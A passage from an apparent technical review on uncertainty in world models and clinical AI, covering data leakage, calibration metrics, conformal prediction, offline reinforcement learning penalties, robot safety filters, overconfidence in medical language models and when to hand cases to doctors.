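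Disagreement can still be useful despite these results. In the low-dimensional physical systems that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, it is high where the model is inaccurate, provided the networks are flexible enough. The researchers end a rollout when the disagreement at one step, or the information lost over all steps so far, passes a limit. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla and Thiele (2026) used ensembles and dropout to shorten training rollouts for a model of a four-legged robot. They matched the usual accuracy with about 72% less rollout computation. But the one-wheeled robot kept collecting real data, which a dosing model with a fixed archive can't do.

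### Missing readings and familiar patients

Patient data can distort an uncertainty estimate before any rollout begins. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, studied recordings of the force under the feet of 165 people, with and without Parkinson's disease, as they walked. The models used 1.28 seconds of a recording to predict a stretch of about a third of a second shortly afterwards. The error measure is squared error as a share of the normal variance, so 0 is a perfect prediction.

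Subramanian then replaced half of each input with average values. For a transformer, a common type of neural network, the error rose from 0.179 to 0.608. The dropout variance should have risen too, but it fell from 0.0295 to 0.0136. Removing half of the sensor channels also raised the error, to 0.652, and lowered the variance, to 0.0119. The variance probably fell because average values make an input look ordinary, although the study did not establish the cause. A hospital model that fills in missing blood tests with averages could fail in the same way, with the lowest variance for the patients who have had the fewest tests.

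Even on complete data, the dropout variance was a poor indicator of error. Within each person, the correlation between the two averaged 0.08 for the transformer and 0.12 for a recurrent network.

The study also shows how a test can overstate what a model knows about new patients. Many medical datasets contain several recordings of each person. If a developer splits them at random, the same people appear in training and in testing, a fault known as leakage. Subramanian removed the overlap in stages, with these errors for the recurrent network:

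| Training and test data | Error |
|---|---|
| Random split, so moments may overlap | 0.123 |
| Same recordings, no overlapping moments | 0.139 |
| Different people | 0.196 |

The error for new people was 60% higher than the error measured with the random split, and overlapping moments explained less than a quarter of the difference. Among 54 people with repeat recordings, the error was 0.156 when the network had trained on another recording of the same person and 0.218 when it had not. In a separate audit of Parkinson's data, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) found that a model that had appeared modestly skilled at predicting severity did no better for new patients than always predicting the average.

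If a developer sets an uncertainty threshold using a leaky test, the threshold will be too lax because it reflects errors on people who were also in the training data. Subramanian's figures come from one dataset and cover only artificial gaps and dropout, and they may differ for other diseases.

### Possible repairs

Wen and colleagues propose that a world model should learn how much evidence it has for each transition, separately from what it predicts. Their measure of doubt is

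u = W/(W + S)

where S is the learned amount of evidence and W, a fixed weight for having none, is 2. With no evidence the doubt is 1, and with S = 198 it is 0.01. A standard Dreamer model in effect assumes that second figure for every transition, including those absent from its data. During training, a penalty lowers S wherever recorded transitions do not hold it up.

Trust in a step is roughly 1 − u, where u is the doubt about that step, and the method multiplies trust along the rollout. With a doubt of 5% per step, trust after 24 steps is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. Because trust is multiplied, a rollout that passes through one very doubtful step cannot regain trust by returning to familiar states. Disagreement went wrong in the robot tasks because it allowed this recovery. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the trust measure gave a warning before each of 20 consecutive falls by a simulated robot, while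 the spread of the prediction gave none. In a navigation task, acting on trust cut the number of steps to the goal from 362 to 190.

Other detectors look for signs of failure inside an existing model. *MEND* (2026) identifies which imagined states are wrong without using labelled examples, and achieves an AUC of up to 0.80. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) derives warning signals from each stage at which a model like Dreamer 4 can go wrong.

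Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates will not be enough, because the problem is how these models learn their transitions. Counting evidence does not solve confounding either, since thousands of confounded records still count as plenty of evidence. Jiménez and colleagues advise developers to use several estimators, check separately for systematic error, and treat any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

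### Checks that need no new patients

A hospital can test an uncertainty estimate on its archive without treating anyone differently:

- Keep all the records of some patients out of training. Start rollouts from their first hour, feed in the doses they received, and compare the imagined hours with the recorded ones. The estimate fails if error climbs from hour to hour while uncertainty stays flat.
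- Delete some readings from those patients' records. Uncertainty should rise along with the error.
- Divide the archive into separate groups of patients, train models on each, and compare their spread with the ensemble's. Jiménez and colleagues use this as a substitute for fresh datasets.
- Alter the input slightly in ways that should not matter, and roll the original and altered versions forward under the same recorded actions. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, proved that the distance between the two rollouts limits how much the alteration can change the prediction error. This measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that predicted the same future for everybody would pass, so they also check that different states stay distinguishable.

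Replaying records tests only doses that enough patients received, so it would say little about the high dose.

Hidden confounding needs a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Jesson and colleagues use Γ, the largest factor by which such a cause could shift a patient's odds of getting a treatment. Suppose 20% of all patients would die on the high dose, but doctors' odds of giving it to those patients were half the average. Those patients would then make up only about 10% of the people who received it, and survival in the archive would be about 90%. A Γ of 2 is therefore enough to erase the high dose's ten-point lead. Correcting for severity alone had a slightly larger effect, lowering the estimate to 78.1%.

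The value of Γ cannot be determined from the archive, so someone who knows how the doctors chose those 40 patients has to judge whether a factor of 2 is plausible.

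## When stated confidence can be relied on

A doctor choosing a dose rarely sees an analysis of hidden confounding. A system is more likely to display a single number, such as "90% chance of survival". The usual requirement for such numbers is calibration, which means about 90% of the patients given a 90% chance survive.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

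P(event happens | stated probability = p) = p

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models that answer medical questions, where the event is that the answer is correct.

Suppose a model forecasts survival for 1,000 new patients on the standard dose and only ever gives three figures:

| Stated chance | Patients | Survivors | Observed rate | Stated minus observed |
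|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 100 | 50% | −10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 0 |
| 98% | 500 | 460 | 92% | +6 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the stated rate, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 98% falls below the diagonal because the model is overconfident, and the point for 40% lies above it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of patients. In the table it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 points. Most models give many different forecasts, so developers first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The choice of bins affects the result. If all 1,000 patients went into one bin, the average forecast would be 81% and the observed rate 80%. The ECE would then be only 1 point, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel.

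The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies. Lower scores are better, and the model in the table scores 0.139. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer this measure because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score. If a patient's true chance of survival is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has 0.30.

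These measures can rank models differently. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against Gemini's 0.056), but Gemini had the better ECE (0.083 against Claude's 0.251). The Brier score also depends on how well a model separates one kind of case from another, which ECE ignores.

### What an average can hide

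A model that gave all 1,000 patients an 80% chance would have an ECE of zero, better than the model in the table, but it would be useless for deciding who needs intensive care. Its Brier score of 0.160 would be worse than the table model's because it doesn't tell patients apart.

The same 80% forecast would also be wrong for both groups in the shock archive. On the standard dose, 98% of mild cases and 72% of severe ones survived, so the forecast would be 18 points too low for mild cases and 8 points too high for severe ones.

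In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) compared the calibration of six language models across 20 medical specialties, asking each model 100 exam questions per specialty. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.1 points for dermatology and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Part of each figure is chance, since even a perfectly calibrated model would typically be about 3 points off in a bin of 50 questions with 90% accuracy. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) also found that the reliability of a model's uncertainty depends on the specialty and the type of question.

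A model's stated confidence can be unreliable in a subgroup of cases narrower than a medical specialty. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was slightly underconfident overall. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, its confidence averaged 73% and it was right in only four of nine trials. Nine trials are too few to estimate the size of this overconfidence, which the overall figures did not show.

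### The forecast that a decision needs

A forecast used to choose a treatment must be calibrated for the outcome under that treatment:

P(survival | stated probability = p, do(dose)) = p

Suppose a model gives every high-dose patient in the archive a 90% chance of survival. It is perfectly calibrated on those records, because 36 of the 40 survived. If the hospital then gave everyone the high dose, about 78% would survive, according to the estimate corrected for severity. The same model's predictions would be about 12 points too high.

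Fan and colleagues also list calibrated uncertainty over the whole course of treatment among the requirements for clinical use. A model might give a range for blood pressure in each of the next 12 hours, with each range right 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, all 12 ranges will be right only 54% of the time. Ranges that are each right 99.6% of the time would guarantee at least a 95% chance that all 12 are right, even if the misses are related, but they would be wider.

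Finally, the forecast should be calibrated for patients like the one being treated. Nobody can check calibration on a single patient, who either lives or dies, so the check needs a group. A narrower group is more relevant to the patient but has fewer cases.

Even calibrated forecasts for each dose can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose half of all patients are young and half are old, with these chances of survival:

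| | Young: stated | Young: true | Old: stated | Old: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 80% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Standard dose | 85% | 85% | 75% | 75% |

Both sets of forecasts are calibrated. For instance, the forecast is an 80% chance of survival for everyone on the high dose, and 80% of all patients would survive on it. But a doctor who chooses the dose with the higher forecast gives young patients the standard dose and old patients the high dose, which is the wrong choice for every patient. The doctor expects 82.5% of patients to survive, but only 77.5% do.

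Decision calibration, which is designed to catch this, requires forecasts to match outcomes among the patients for whom a given decision rule would pick each action. The example fails this requirement because the rule picks the high dose for old patients, whose stated chance is 80% but true chance is 70%. The requirement matters even more when a program compares many options, because picking the one that looks best favours overestimates.

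### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range with a guaranteed success rate, even if the model is poor. For blood pressure an hour after a dose, it works like this:

1. The developer sets aside n patients who played no part in training.
2. For each one, the developer records the error, which is the distance between predicted and actual blood pressure.
3. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the permitted rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up.
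4. Each new prediction gets a range that extends by that error in both directions.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the old patients and the new one is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the error at rank k is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. A bad model has larger errors, so its ranges are wider, but they still contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

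With the archive's 40 high-dose patients and a target of 95%, the rank is ⌈41 × 0.95⌉ = 39. If the 39th smallest error is 14 points and the model predicts a blood pressure of 70, the range is 56 to 84. In practice, fewer than 40 patients would be available for this calculation, because the model has to learn about the high dose from some of them.

For 98%, the rank is ⌈41 × 0.98⌉ = 41, but there is no 41st error, so the range is unbounded. The same happens at 95% for the ten severe cases, where the rank is 11. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 cases, a 98% guarantee 49 and a 99% guarantee 99.

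An unbounded range is the correct answer here. A new patient's error has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten recorded ones, so a range based on the largest of them guarantees only about 91% coverage. A finite 95% range for severe cases requires a further assumption, such as errors that follow a bell curve. For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, the equivalent of an unbounded range is a forecast that the patient may live or die.

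The guarantee is also an average over patients. In a population with three mild cases to every severe one, like the 40 high-dose patients, the ranges could be right for 98% of mild cases and only 86% of severe ones and still be right 95% of the time overall. Calibrating each group separately would prevent this, but there are too few severe cases to do so.

### Alarms for a surgical robot

Robot researchers use the same formula to decide when a machine should raise an alarm. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested it on four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. For each task, they trained a world model on successful demonstrations. The model learned to predict what the camera should show shortly after a given series of movements, and a score measured how much the real image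 differed from the prediction.

The researchers then recorded 19 more successful runs and noted the highest score in each. With α at 5%, the threshold's rank among these scores is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the alarm sounds when a new score exceeds all 19. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest score, the guarantee covers the whole run, and at most 5% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm at any point.

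The test set had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, some in simulation and some on a real robot with synthetic tissue. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of the failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. It took about a second on average to detect a failure. With a fixed camera it gave no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures. When the detector used the world model's own uncertainty instead of the score, it caught 4.1% of failures with the wrist camera.

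All three versions used the same formula and had the same guarantee. It covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. During surgery, a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm, and estimating how often failures go undetected requires examples of failures. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused most of the failures they studied. The wrist camera detected 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally.

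The 5% limit is also an average over possible sets of 19 runs. There is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of the 19 scores in the top 10% of successful runs. A hospital with such a set would get false alarms in more than 10% of successful runs.

Some developers treat the guarantee as approximate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction that turns n into n + 1 and therefore describes its error level as approximate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that readings taken close together in time are not exchangeable, and that worn parts and drifting sensors also weaken the guarantee.

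### When the patients or the policy change

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. If a hospital calibrates its ranges on mostly mild cases and then treats mostly severe ones, the new errors may be larger than the old ones, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

A new policy itself causes a shift in the data by changing who receives each dose and, over several hours, which states patients reach. Forecasts can also cause a shift. If doctors give extra care to patients with a low predicted chance of survival, more of those patients survive, and a model that was calibrated before anyone used it becomes too pessimistic.

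Tibshirani, Barber and co-authors published a weighted version of conformal prediction in 2019 that can correct for some shifts. It weights each old case by the expected future share of such patients divided by their share of the calibration data. Suppose the hospital plans to give everyone the high dose. Mild cases make up 75% of the 40 calibration patients but 30.3% of all patients, so each gets a weight of 0.303/0.75, or about 0.40. Each severe case gets 0.697/0.25, or about 2.79.

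The new patient also receives a weight, which represents an error not yet observed. For a severe case, this weight is 2.79 out of a total of 42.79, or 6.5%. That exceeds the permitted 5%, so the 95% range is unbounded again. A new mild case has only 1% of the total weight and gets a finite range. The correction also makes the estimate less stable, because 40 patients with such unequal weights provide about as much information as 19 with equal weights.

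The weights must be right, and they can correct only for recorded differences between patients. If doctors chose the 40 patients partly for a reason nobody wrote down, the guarantee fails. Weighting can't help with a dose twice the high dose, because there are no cases of it to weight. When a policy makes a new decision every hour, the weights for successive decisions are multiplied together, and a few patients can end up with nearly all the weight.

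Gibbs and Candès introduced an online version in 2021 that needs no weights. It adjusts the permitted miss rate after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 4.05%, which widens the next range. It takes 19 outcomes inside the range to undo this. The long-run share of misses approaches 5% no matter how the patients change.

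But this method adapts only after it has missed, so it is a form of trial and error. It also needs each outcome soon after the forecast, which is impossible when the outcome is ten-year survival. And because the guarantee is a long-run average, many of the misses could fall in the first weeks of a new epidemic.

### Whether medical language models know when they are wrong

Doctors and patients increasingly ask language models medical questions, and the models can attach a confidence to each answer. Researchers usually test this confidence on exam questions with an answer key. In these tests, the confidence is the probability that the answer matches the key, which is different from the probability that a patient survives a treatment.

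On ordinary exam questions, some models' stated confidence matches their accuracy fairly well. In the study by Boie and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 6.0 points, and GPT-4o the highest, at 12.7. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth of six in calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 non-medical questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the one human tested (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random with 25% confidence.

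A model's stated confidence is less reliable when no answer is right. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 exam questions, then replaced the correct option in each with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Mean stated confidence | Chose "insufficient information" after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% |
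| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% |

GPT-5 was nearly calibrated on the original questions, but when the correct option was removed, it chose a wrong one four times out of five, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. It gave wrong answers with at least 80% confidence on 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. Warning the models that details might be missing hardly changed their confidence on the original questions.

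The changed questions contain enough information and lack only a correct option, so a model might reasonably treat the task as choosing the best remaining answer. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) reports a test that avoids this ambiguity by hiding the question itself, and the models still rarely abstained.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) found the same tendency in five frontier models, which chose an answer for between 53% and 82% of questions that had no correct option. The models also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 open-ended health questions. Instructions that stressed safety reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving models an explicit option to abstain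 helps much more than making them larger or using elaborate prompts.

A model's abstention can be a useful signal. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had lower confidence in the cases they labelled "unknown". But models may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 the same 200 partial or complete descriptions of synthetic patients. Each model could diagnose, request another fact or refer the case to a doctor, and the three did not all make the same choice in 137 cases. Qwen requested another fact half the time even when the description was complete.

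A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect how hard a case is. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested three low- to mid-priced models on photographs from 78 patients. The models' confidence ratings, on a scale of one to five, had almost no relation to the difficulty of the case and were too high for how often dermatologists agreed with the diagnoses. Dermatologists often disagree with each other, so some of the models' disagreements with them may not be errors.

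Training is one likely cause of overconfidence in models. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which tuning models to follow instructions and please users raised their accuracy but inflated their confidence.

The newest models have better diagnostic scores, but a correct diagnosis is only part of a safe consultation. In *KlinikeBench* by Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly diagnosed 90.7% of simulated patients, but it also asked all the necessary questions and completed all the required steps in only 29.4% of cases. The benchmark did not measure confidence, but even a perfectly calibrated 90% confidence in the diagnosis would not show whether the model had skipped a necessary test.

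Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Like an ensemble, this fails when every answer contains the same mistake. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from a small model, Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 746 exam questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong.

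To find such errors, the researchers checked whether the eight explanations supported one another and whether the answers survived opposing evidence. Wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for correct ones. The researchers then used calibration questions to set a cut-off intended to keep the error rate below 15%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and left the rest unanswered, which lowered the error rate by about four percentage points, to 9%. The 15% limit is guaranteed only if new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

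## Turning uncertainty into caution, refusal or a request for help

An uncertainty estimate protects a patient only if it changes what somebody does. A range of 77% to 96% shown beside the high dose makes no difference if the doctor gives the dose regardless. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, observes that many studies calculate uncertainty without specifying what should follow from it. A system could recommend a treatment, defer, gather more information, restrict the available actions or pass the case to a person. Developers can also make a policy cautious during training.

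### A price on model error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, changed the reward that a policy earns inside a world model. For each imagined step,

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ is the price of a unit of error. Training then proceeds as usual.

The reasoning behind the simulation lemma gives a value for the penalty weight λ. On the 50-point scale used there, with one point for each hour alive, misplacing a share u of the probability changes the value of what follows by at most 50u, or 49u after one step of discounting. Setting λ to 49 covers this worst case. An error of 1% then incurs a penalty of 0.49 points an hour, about half the reward. At 3% the penalty exceeds the reward, so an imagined patient who dies at once scores better than one who survives, unless death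 carries its own penalty.

Yu and colleagues proved that if the error estimate u is never smaller than the model's true error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. Nobody has such an estimate for a complex system, so in practice they used the spread predicted by an ensemble. That spread can be falsely low when a rollout drifts back to familiar states, and the guarantee then fails.

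*MOReL* (2020) instead sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown, and any unknown step sends the rollout to a permanent halt state with a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. That may suit a robot, but in medicine Zhao warns against expressing absolute exclusions only as large negative rewards, since an optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere. By that standard, developers should remove a forbidden dose from the list of actions rather than only penalise it.

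The value assigned to a stopped rollout also affects whether the policy learns to avoid unknown regions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in those regions with no further reward. This discourages the policy from entering them if it earns a point for every hour the patient is alive. But if it loses a point for every hour the patient is in intensive care, stopping avoids further penalties, so the policy may learn to enter unknown regions.

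A third technique discards unreliable rollouts before the policy learns from them. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, measured the disagreement u among small networks at every imagined step. Because disagreement usually grows during a rollout, they kept a running mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for each step t, and flagged a step when

u > μₜ + β × σₜ

The program discards a rollout if the share of flagged steps reaches a set limit. In simulated highway driving, its average reward was 476, compared with 375 for the third version of Dreamer, but its crash intensity was also higher (3,064 against 2,449). The comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because the system also gave the policy a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Such a bonus makes sense only where a program can practise. The cut-off is relative, so if the model is equally unsure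 about every rollout, the program discards few of them.

### How much caution to apply

A simple pessimistic rule for the drug example is to choose the dose whose 95% interval has the higher lower bound. The lower bound is 77% for the high dose and 79% for the standard dose, so following the rule means choosing the standard dose.

This choice is fragile. With 90% intervals, the lower ends are 79.5% for the high dose and 79.3% for the standard dose, so the high dose would be chosen instead. At 95%, adding twenty more high-dose patients, 18 of whom survived, would also reverse the choice. The right interval level can't be determined from the archive, because it depends on how much worse it is to adopt a bad dose than to miss a good one. Setting the penalty weight λ in MOPO involves the same judgement.

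The lower limit also does not account for confounding, so adding enough patients chosen in the same way as the 40 would make the rule favour the high dose.

Too much caution can also hurt performance. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data contain expert decisions. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argued that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be too unreliable to support this kind of caution. Their alternative lowers the estimated value of imagined cases relative to recorded ones. Uncertainty penalties can still work outside simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used one to train policies for real robots.

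### Weaning patients off heart pumps

Some patients in shock need a small pump that moves blood from the heart into the aorta. As they recover, doctors turn the pump down in steps, a process called weaning. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a weaning policy on the records of 379 patients, averaging 65.5 hours each.

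They argue that MOPO's penalty suits such records badly because it mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Patients on a pump also receive drugs and surgery that the device does not record, so their readings vary a lot even in common situations. MOPO penalises those situations as if the model lacked data. The new method, CORMPO, penalises rarity instead:

u(s, a) = τ − log p(s, a)

Here p is the density of similar recorded cases and τ is a threshold. When p exceeds τ, the penalty becomes a bonus. In the shock archive, the standard dose is 249 times as common as the high dose. All else being equal, the high dose's u would be higher by log 249, or about 5.5, regardless of the survival rates.

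Tumay and colleagues compared the policies in a simulator trained on the pump records:

| Policy | Physiological reward | Abrupt changes (lower is better) | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded choices | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of the doctors | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO (no penalty) | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

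The reward reflects blood pressure, heart rate and the strength of the pulse. MOPO scored slightly below MBPO, which has no penalty, but the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. In a separate test on synthetic data, adding noise to the training data reduced MOPO's reward by 10.6% and CORMPO's by less than 0.1%, which supports the explanation about noise.

These figures come from a simulator and cover periods of six hours. The doctors' score also comes from the simulator, and it doesn't account for the drugs and operations that may have guided their choices. A score near zero for abrupt changes is not clearly good, since doctors eventually have to turn the pump down. Tumay and colleagues devised the measures of stability themselves and still plan to have intensive care doctors review them. Abiomed, which makes heart pumps, helped to fund the work and employs one of its authors.

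### When caution locks in the old treatment

A hospital that follows the pessimistic rule gives everyone the standard dose, so the number of high-dose patients stays at 40 and uncertainty about that dose never shrinks. Ni and colleagues, whose NEUBAY system first appeared in December 2025, object to this caution. A conservative method judges each policy by its result in roughly the worst model that fits the records, while their Bayesian method averages the policy's results over all plausible models, weighted by probability. If every survival rate is equally likely beforehand, the average for the high dose is 37/42, or 88%, so the Bayesian method would choose it over the standard dose.

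Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two levers and 100 pulls. One lever pays out half the time, and the records contain no pulls of the other. With a large enough penalty, a policy always pulls the familiar lever. The Bayesian policy trains on many models, and the unfamiliar lever is better in some and worse in others. It learns to try that lever briefly and then keep pulling whichever pays more. This wastes a few pulls if the unfamiliar lever is worse, but increases the payout on nearly all the remaining pulls if it is better.

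On robot benchmarks, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but did worse where coverage was narrow. Adding a small penalty left its average score on 12 walking and running datasets at about 80, while a large one cut it to 57. But the effect varied a lot, and on one dataset from a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

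The Bayesian approach does better with the levers because it tries the unfamiliar one during use. Suppose a new drug saves either 90% or 40% of patients, with equal odds, while the standard drug saves 80%. A hospital has 1,000 patients to treat, and trying the new drug on ten is enough to tell which case is true. If the hospital then gives the remaining patients the better drug, the trial saves 100 extra lives if the new drug is good and loses four if it is bad, an average gain of 48. But this is an experiment on ten people, so it needs the consent and monitoring of a clinical trial, and a policy should not start it on its own.

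If the results take years to appear, all 1,000 patients may receive the drug before anyone knows its effect. That would lose 150 lives on average, so the Bayesian method would also choose the standard drug. Dropping explicit caution makes most sense when past decisions were poor, results arrive quickly and a failed attempt does little harm. A conservative method should do better when the records come from good doctors and mistakes are irreversible.

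### Overriding risky actions

Even a cautiously trained policy can propose a dangerous action. A safety filter checks each action just before a machine carries it out. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one for robots that works as follows:

1. The ordinary policy, or a human operator, proposes an action, and a world model predicts the next state.
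2. A learned safety value estimates how close the robot would come to failure from that state, even if it then did everything possible to stay safe. "Failure" includes known accidents and any predicted step whose epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold.
3. If the value is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action.
4. Otherwise a backup policy, trained only to stay safe, chooses the action.

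Uncertainty has to count as failure because a world model can predict impossible escapes. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a certain hazard. When the model simulated the car driving into it, the car jumped to a safe place in the next prediction, so a filter that ignored uncertainty could allow the move.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on familiar runs, which again limits only false alarms. They then tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

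| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Including epistemic uncertainty in the filter halved the failures compared with using no filter. Using total uncertainty, which also counts chance, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the filter also reduced collapses when the researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. Seo and colleagues offer no guarantee for the whole system, and they assume the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

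Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a newer filter, Dyna-SAuR, that replaces a risky action with the nearest safe one. It cut failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, though it again comes without a rigorous guarantee. The filter becomes less restrictive as the robot collects data, which a system with a fixed archive cannot do.

### Refusing to simulate a treatment

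In CaMeWM, the tumour simulator, the restraint comes earlier. Its 5% rule prevents it from simulating treatments that similar patients rarely received, so the doctor never sees a realistic scan of an outcome that the records cannot support.

Gao and colleagues report that this rule never led to a refusal in their test. They had limited the study in advance to two common treatments, which 50 and 29 patients had received, and the average estimated probability of the recommended treatment was about 60%. The test therefore provides no evidence of how well the rule catches unsupported requests.

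The rule also measures the share of patients who received a treatment, not the number. The 29 patients were 37% of the sample, so their treatment passed easily. The high dose in the shock archive fails even though 40 patients received it, yet a treatment that only four patients had received could pass in a sample of 79. A hospital could reasonably require both a minimum share and a minimum number.

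CaMeWM simulates eight futures for each permitted treatment and ranks the treatments by average survival time minus 1.96 × s/√8, where s is the standard deviation across the futures. Simulating 800 futures would shrink this margin to about a tenth of its size without adding data from any more patients, so Gao and colleagues do not treat the result as a calibrated confidence limit.

### When to hand over a case

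A refusal leaves a patient who still needs treatment. Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 units and handing the case to a doctor costs 2, which covers the doctor's time, the delay and the doctor's own mistakes. If p is the system's chance of error, then

expected cost of acting alone = 100 × p

expected cost of handing over = 2

Acting alone has the lower expected loss only when p, the probability of an error, is below 2/100, or 2%. In general, the threshold is the loss from handing over divided by the loss from an error.

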